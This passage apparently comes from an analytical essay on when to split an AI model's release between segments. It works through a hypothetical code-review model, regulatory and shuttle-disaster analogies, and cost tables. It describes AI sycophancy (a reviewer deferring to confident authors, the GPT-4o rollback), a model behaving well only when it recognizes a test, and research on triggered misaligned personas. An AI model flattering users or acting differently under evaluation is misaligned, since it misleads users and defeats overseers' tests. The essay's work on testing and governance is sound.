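UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires carmakers to have a system for managing updates. An approval authority assesses that system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Before each update, the maker has to answer several questions:

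- Which vehicles is the update for, and is it compatible with the hardware and software they already have?
- Which other systems depend on the one that is changing?
- Does the update affect any approved system, or any characteristic on which its approval was based?
- Does it add, change or switch on a function that the car did not have at approval?
- Could it affect anything else the car needs to operate safely?

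The maker has to record the answers, the purpose of the update and the vehicles it targets. It can also use an identification number for the software behind each approval. The steering number, for example, identifies the software relevant to UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering. If a software change requires a new or extended approval, the number must change. An inspector can then compare the number on a car with the maker's records.

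Suppose an update improves lane-keeping but responds too slowly on cars with an older steering motor. The maker can list only cars with the newer motor as targets. This is a scoped release, and choosing which vehicles to update is a normal part of planning under the regulation. But if the update changes how the steering meets Regulation No. 79, the maker still needs the authority's approval for the targeted cars, even though the update goes to fewer vehicles.

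Regulation No. 156 also covers failed updates, but in a different sense from the FDA's plans. If an over-the-air installation fails or stops halfway, the car must return to its previous version or enter a safe state. This rule does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car steer badly.

### What carries over to code review

The code-review company could borrow the FDA's approach by writing the split into its release plan before it tests the candidate. The plan would define routine and critical changes, set the 2-point margin for each, and state that the candidate will handle only the segments that pass. If the candidate then failed in an unexpected way, the company would keep the incumbent and write a new plan, with fresh test cases, instead of moving the boundary to fit the results. The company could also follow the car regulation by recording which systems each update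 might affect, including those that aren't being changed but depend on the part that is.

In some ways, the company has an easier task than a drug regulator. It can use a router to block the candidate from payments code, while the regulator relies on thousands of doctors to follow a drug's label. The company can also keep testing the candidate on copies of critical changes, whereas nobody can test prasugrel on stroke patients without exposing them to the risk.

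The code-review company's evidence goes out of date much faster. The 2007 trial's results still apply to the drug that pharmacies sell today, whereas a test of one candidate model is weak evidence about the next. Engineers might also rearrange their code to get a faster review, but patients don't change their medical histories to get a newer drug. And a patient who takes prasugrel bears both its benefit and its risk, which makes it easier to justify weighing one against the other. At the code-review company, engineers save the four minutes, while customers are harmed if the review misses a payments bug.

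The largest difference is independent approval. The FDA had to approve prasugrel, and the people who judged the trial's outcomes did not know which drug each patient had taken. At a software company, one team may build the candidate, choose the margin, draw the boundary and decide whether the test passed. The company could give its security team a veto and not tell the people judging missed defects which model had reviewed each change. That would remove some of the bias, but the security team would still answer to the same executives, who could overrule it when a release was late.

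Software companies also face weaker legal liability than device makers. A device maker that releases a failed update to a subgroup outside its plan risks breaking the law even if no patient is hurt. A software company that ignores its own release plan usually breaks only an internal rule. Customers might sue after a security breach, or a contract might require certain checks, but any penalty tends to come after the harm and to depend on somebody tracing the harm to the review. Code for a regulated product is the exception. If the company's reviewer approves software for a ventilator or a car's brakes, the product's maker must still meet the regulator's rules, whichever model approved the change.

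## When splitting a release is defensible

The case for a split release depends on five premises. For the code-review company, the argument runs as follows:

1. The candidate's failure is confined to critical changes.
2. The company can keep critical changes away from the candidate.
3. Using the candidate on routine changes does little harm to critical code by other routes.
4. The incumbent reviews critical changes acceptably well.
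5. Delaying the candidate for routine changes has a real cost.
6. Therefore, splitting the release is better than holding all of it back.

The conclusion follows only if the delay would be worse than the harm that remains after the split, so the company has to estimate both. The argument also leaves out the option of fixing the candidate model. If engineers could do that in a week, waiting might be better than building a router.

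### A weakness that shows only on hard cases

Critical changes are often harder to review than routine ones. If a candidate model is weak on hard cases of every kind, the weakness might appear only in critical changes, because most routine defects are easy enough for both models to catch. The weakness would then look specific to critical code.

Suppose one in ten defective routine changes is as hard as a typical critical one, and the candidate's miss rate on those is 6 points higher than the incumbent's. The miss rate for the whole routine segment would rise by only 0.6 points, well within the margin. But with 190 of these hard routine defects a month, the candidate would miss about 11 more than the incumbent, nearly twice the six misses that the split prevents in critical code.

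The company can check for this by comparing the two models on defects of equal difficulty, measured, for example, by how many files a reviewer has to read. If the new model does as well as the old one on hard routine defects, the premise holds. If it does worse, the company should keep the old model for every change that needs a lot of reading, whatever its subject.

### Moving the boundary after a failed test

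A sceptic could say that the company is dodging its own guardrail, because the candidate failed and the company shrank the release until what remained passed. If a team may always do that, the guardrail can never block a candidate completely.

However, narrowing a release is different from loosening the standard, because withdrawing the candidate from payments code removes a known risk that raising the margin from 2 points to 7 would leave in place. The objection is strongest when a team uses the same results to draw the boundary and to justify the release, which is how false subgroup findings arise. The company could allow one redrawn boundary per candidate, test it on fresh cases, and hold back the whole update if that boundary also fails.

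### Failures of skill and failures of disposition

Splitting a release is easier to defend when the new model lacks a skill that low-risk changes don't require. For example, a model that misses login defects because it reads too few files can still correct spelling, which requires no other files. A tendency to deceive or flatter people is different because it may affect the model's behavior in every segment.

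Suppose the candidate has learned to please authors by approving changes they defend confidently. Engineers defend payments changes at length and rarely defend spelling corrections, so the extra misses would appear mainly in payments code. Keeping the old model for payments would prevent those misses, but the candidate would still approve a destructive clean-up elsewhere if its author insisted it was safe.

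The company can test whether the candidate model defers to authors by changing the pressure on it while keeping the code the same. It could submit 400 defective routine changes twice, once with a neutral description and once with a note that a senior engineer has already approved the work. If the candidate's miss rate rises from 4% to 12% and the incumbent's barely changes, the candidate is deferring. Deception is harder to test for. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass in every segment, so its good results on routine changes would prove little.

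Research on emergent misalignment suggests that a general problem can look local. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects as broad but uneven across test questions, so a tester who asked the wrong questions might conclude that the problem affected only a few subjects. Dubiński and colleagues found that bad behaviour hidden behind a trigger spread to unrelated topics once something set it off. The triggers were hard to predict. In one experiment, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring back a harmful persona.

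Some failures of this kind do stay local. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training four models on well-behaved examples made them misbehave in related situations, with little change elsewhere. The main exception was privacy, where safety training raised one small model's rate of misaligned answers to 13%. According to the paper, general alignment tests may miss such narrow effects. The company should therefore assume that a failure of disposition affects every segment until it has tested each one directly.

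### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, a flaw in the model's disposition. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Given good results and only a vague warning, OpenAI launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

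OpenAI's trials with users count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as the training did, so an answer that won approval through flattery could score well in both. The code-review company would make a similar mistake if it trained a reviewer to satisfy authors and then judged the reviewer by how satisfied they were.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. It began the full rollback on Monday.

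Limiting the update to certain topics would not have contained the problem, because flattery can affect any conversation in which a user has a plan, an opinion or a grievance. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations and got them. Keeping the old model for medical subjects might have prevented that answer, but the new model would still have praised a reckless business plan.

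OpenAI also couldn't have separated the affected uses from the rest, because it hadn't identified the failure. The better choice was to hold the whole update until the testers could explain what bothered them. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a company that held every update for months over one tester's unease would release very little. A short delay for a targeted test would have been much less disruptive. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

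### How exceptions become normal

Technical controls keep critical changes away from the candidate model only as long as nobody alters the controls. Even if few critical changes reach the candidate, managers can move the boundary between low-risk and critical changes, and each move may look reasonable.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of drift the *normalization of deviance*, in which an organization gradually accepts departures from its own standards. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. Gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights, although the design didn't allow for any erosion.

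According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find misconduct but discovered that NASA had consistently followed its own decision process. Engineers made a fix after each problem, the shuttle kept returning, and the erosion came to look like an acceptable risk. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that NASA's engineers and managers had come to share a view of the problem that let them continue despite repeated warning signs.

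The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. It was 36°F at liftoff. A 53°F limit would have worked like a scoped release, stopping this launch but allowing flights in warmer weather. But the booster seals had also eroded on warmer flights, so the limit wouldn't have fixed the underlying defect.

NASA repeated the pattern with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. In 2003 a piece hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how the first decision to accept foam damage became a precedent, and how each safe return seemed to justify accepting more. After a large piece hit another shuttle in October 2002, managers set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight,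 then postponed it until after Columbia's.

If the code-review company split the release, it would be officially accepting a known failure. Suppose that after three months without a visible incident, a manager proposes letting the candidate review infrastructure changes, which are 1,000 of the 5,000 critical changes. About 20 of them are defective each month, of which the incumbent misses 1 and the candidate 2.2. If one missed defect in ten causes a visible incident, the chance of three months without one is 74% with the incumbent and 52% with the candidate. The manager would therefore learn very little from a trial without incidents.

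Adams and colleagues draw a more optimistic lesson from Meta's decision to relax RADAR's risk threshold, suggesting that developers can loosen cautious thresholds step by step as their operational confidence grows. Meta has far more experience than NASA did, with hundreds of thousands of reviewed changes compared with 24 flights before Challenger. It can also pause any type of automation that causes an incident. But the paper gives no separate safety figures for the changes admitted under the relaxed threshold.

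The shuttle comparison is a stronger argument against a waiver than against a split, because NASA kept flying with the flaw, whereas a split keeps critical changes away from the flawed model. A split becomes more like a waiver each time someone widens the released segment without a new test. The company can prevent this by requiring the same evidence for every extension as for the original release.

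### The people who keep the old model

The company may consider the incumbent acceptable only because it is familiar. A non-inferiority test can't show whether the incumbent is good enough, since it only compares the candidate with the incumbent and would pass a candidate that is equally bad. The company also needs a fixed limit, such as a miss rate of no more than 7% on critical changes. It should also measure the incumbent on recent changes, because a model that did well on last year's payments code may do worse on this year's.

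Another objection is that people in the held-back segment get an inferior product. At the code-review company, payments engineers wait ten minutes instead of six, but their customers get better protection than the candidate model would provide. The objection is stronger for frontier models. With Fable 5, biologists got a weaker model because someone else might misuse a stronger one. Anthropic acknowledged that the block would frustrate legitimate users.

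Biologists were little worse off than under a full hold, but they may still have fallen behind people in other fields, and that disadvantage grows the longer the split lasts. A developer can reduce it by giving vetted users separate access to the new model, as Anthropic now does for life scientists.

### What delay costs, and who presses for a repair

Teams that want to release an update have a reason to exaggerate the harm of waiting. For example, cutting the review from ten minutes to six saves no time if every code change must also pass automated tests that run at the same time and take 12 minutes. The company should measure how much sooner finished work reaches users, as well as how fast the model responds.

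A delay can even please investors. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A share price doesn't measure what users lose by waiting, but the rise is a reason to doubt that a pause must be commercially disastrous.

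Splitting also reduces the pressure to repair the candidate. Suppose maintaining the split, including audits and extra tests, is as much of a burden as 270 hours of waiting a month. If the company holds everything back, a successful repair would save about 6,670 hours of waiting a month. With the split running, a repair would save only the 333 hours that critical changes would still spend waiting, plus the equivalent of 270 hours in upkeep. The benefit of a repair falls by 91%, so managers have a good reason to give the engineers other work.

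Anthropic kept improving its biology block after Fable 5's launch, but many of its users wanted the restriction gone. At the code-review company, only engineers who wait four extra minutes may notice the split, so it needs an expiry date to create pressure to repair the candidate. If nobody repairs it, the company will depend on an ageing incumbent that its provider may retire.

### Comparing the four options

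To compare waiting time with missed defects, the company has to value both in dollars. Suppose an hour of waiting costs $10, since engineers can usually do other work while they wait, and 4% of defective critical changes leak to the candidate, so the split causes 0.24 extra misses a month. The last three columns of the table show the monthly gain or loss compared with holding everything, depending on the average cost of a missed critical defect.

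| Option | Hours saved per month | Extra critical misses per month | $500 per miss | $20,000 per miss | $1 million per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship everything | 6,667 | 6 | +$64,000 | −$53,000 | −$5.9 million |
| Split, after upkeep | 6,063 | 0.24 | +$61,000 | +$56,000 | −$179,000 |
| Repair first, once repaired | 6,667 | up to 2 | at least +$66,000 | at least +$27,000 | as low as −$1.9 million |

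Splitting is the best immediate choice when a missed critical defect costs between about $1,000 and $250,000 on average. Below that range, shipping everything is better because the misses cost less than the split's upkeep and lost time. Above it, even a little leakage costs more than the split saves.

The repair row is calculated for a repaired model that only just meets the guardrail, with a 7% miss rate on critical changes. At $20,000 per miss, that model is worth less than the split it would replace. A repair that lowered the miss rate to the incumbent's 5% would be worth about $67,000 a month at any severity, but the company gets none of that while it waits for the repair.

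The company can run a split while it repairs the candidate. If the work of setting up the split is equivalent to 3,000 hours of waiting, the split makes up for it in about two weeks. If engineers are confident they can finish the repair sooner than that, the split isn't worth setting up.

How much leakage the company can tolerate depends on severity:

| Average cost of a missed critical defect | Leakage above which holding is better |
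|---|---|
| $20,000 | 51% |
| $100,000 | 10% |
| $250,000 | 4% |
| $1 million | 1% |

Spillover can reverse the choice more easily. At $20,000 per miss and 4% leakage, about three extra misses a month by other routes would cancel the benefit of the split. In the earlier example, defects in shared libraries caused four, which would leave the company $24,000 a month worse off than holding back the whole release. Moving those libraries into the held-back segment would cost only about $1,900 a month in lost time.

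The strongest objection to the claim that spillover is small is that the company can't list in advance every way the new model could affect safety-critical work. But it can compare teams that use the split with teams that don't, and end the split if critical work suffers for a reason nobody predicted.

Even the paired analysis of the routine test could not rule out about 13 extra routine misses a month. At $20,000 per critical miss, those extra misses would reverse the choice only if each cost more than about $4,300.

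### Conditions for a split

The company has to show evidence that each premise holds. The table adds another condition, that the failure comes from a lack of skill.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The failure is confined | The candidate passes on routine changes, including hard ones, with segments fixed in advance |
| It is a failure of skill | Engineers know the cause, and pressure from authors doesn't increase the misses |
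| The boundary holds | Leakage among defective critical changes is below the level at which holding is better |
| Spillover is small | Engineers catch as many planted defects in critical code as before |
| The incumbent is acceptable | Its recent miss rate on critical changes is below a fixed limit |
| Delay has a real cost | Finished work reaches users sooner in a trial on routine changes |

If evidence is missing, the company should hold the update. NASA did the opposite during Columbia's last flight. Engineers wanted images of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove without them that the shuttle was unsafe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

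#### An independent decision-maker

The person who approves the split should not be responsible for the metric the update is meant to improve. If a manager's bonus depends on faster reviews, that manager shouldn't decide whether the faster model is safe enough. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that the board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and all waivers to them. NASA responded by appointing separate authorities for engineering, safety and health.

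Independence also requires separate funding and the ability to run tests. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that NASA created a new safety office after Challenger, but that safety staff at its centres still depended on funds from the activities they oversaw and couldn't run their own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions. The code-review company should therefore give its decision-maker a separate budget, access to the raw results and the power to order another test.

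The decision-maker must also be free to hold back the entire release. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about powerful AI in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

#### Disclosure

Engineers should know which model reviewed their change, and the people responsible for critical systems should know the miss rate in each segment. Customers whose safety depends on the code should know about any serious limitation. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail. It has since promised to list known limitations even for small updates.

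Publishing the boundary could help an author get around it. The company can reduce this risk by disclosing which subjects stay on the old model but not the classifier's instructions. Controls on the server should protect the boundary even from people who know where it is.

#### An expiry date

A six-month limit would suit the code-review company. It needs about four months to collect 400 new defective critical changes, which leaves two months to test a repaired model and decide. The six months must also end well before the old model is retired.

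When the split expires, all changes should go back to the incumbent unless the decision-maker renews it. Going back adds more than 6,000 hours of waiting a month for the company, so managers have a reason to finish the repair on time. If the candidate took over every change instead, a team could get a full release just by waiting.

The decision-maker may renew the split if new tests support it, and should publish the number of renewals. Without an enforced limit, exceptions can go unreviewed for years. The space shuttle program had waivers for 3,233 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

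#### A re-entry test

A repaired version of the candidate has to pass the guardrail in both segments on fresh cases before it can review critical changes. Passing doesn't oblige the company to release it, because a model at the 7% limit could still be worth less than the split. The decision-maker should compare the repaired model with the split again, using the repaired model's measured miss rate. If the repaired model is the better choice, the company can first run it on copies of critical changes, then release it in stages.

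The company also needs a rule for withdrawing the candidate from routine changes. It could return the whole segment to the incumbent if the candidate failed a later test or a routine change caused a serious incident in a critical system. The company should write this rule before the release, while nobody is used to the faster model.

### Three hard cases

#### The cause is unknown

A split is harder to defend when nobody can explain why the candidate fails on critical changes but passes on routine ones. The company then can't tell which untested changes share the weakness, or rule out a failure of disposition. The prasugrel exclusion was easier to accept because researchers had a plausible reason for the extra bleeding.

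The company should hold most of the update, but it could release the candidate for a few change types that it has tested directly and in which a missed defect does little damage. If documentation and formatting account for 40,000 changes a month, this small release would save 160,000 minutes a month, or 40% of the full saving. The company should exclude code clean-ups, because one that looks harmless can delete a security check. If the pressure test shows that the candidate defers to authors, the company should delay even the small release.

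#### One leaked case could be catastrophic

Suppose one in every 1,000 missed critical defects causes $1 billion of damage. Each miss then costs at least $1 million on average. At 4% leakage, the split would cause an extra disaster only about once in 350 years, but its expected cost of $240,000 a month would still be about four times the value of the time saved.

The incumbent is a much greater danger in this case, because its five misses a month would cause a disaster about every 17 years. The company should therefore first have people approve all critical changes. Leakage would then matter more, because a leaked change would escape that review. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 defective critical changes leak, the company would need to observe about 30,000 without a leak, which would take 25 years.

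Testing alone therefore can't justify the split. The company needs a separate barrier, such as a permission check on the candidate's account. The barrier shouldn't use the same list of files as the router, because one missing entry would make both fail. If the company can't build an independent barrier, it should hold back the update.

A frontier developer has a harder problem because it can't identify every dangerous request from a list of files. Anthropic's broad biology block at Fable 5's launch was more defensible than a narrow one would have been, but the company's tests couldn't rule out a later breach. When a single breach could be disastrous, limiting the model to vetted users is easier to defend than giving it to everyone behind a classifier.

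#### The incumbent is itself unsafe

Suppose the old model misses 15% of serious defects in critical code and the new model misses 21%. Keeping the old model for critical changes avoids the higher miss rate, but the company still misses 15 serious defects a month. At $20,000 each, they cost $300,000, about five times what the split saves. Neither holding the release nor splitting it is acceptable unless people take over the critical changes.

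Engineers would need about 2,500 hours a month to review all 5,000 critical changes at half an hour each. If the company doesn't have enough engineers, it can review changes to logins and payments first and postpone less urgent critical changes. It can still release the candidate for routine changes if the other conditions hold, because that decision doesn't depend on who reviews the critical ones.

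The answer changes if the candidate misses 11% and the incumbent misses 15%. Both exceed the fixed limit of 7%, but holding the update would keep the worse model on payments code. The company should then use the candidate for critical changes temporarily, with a person approving each change until a model meets the limit.
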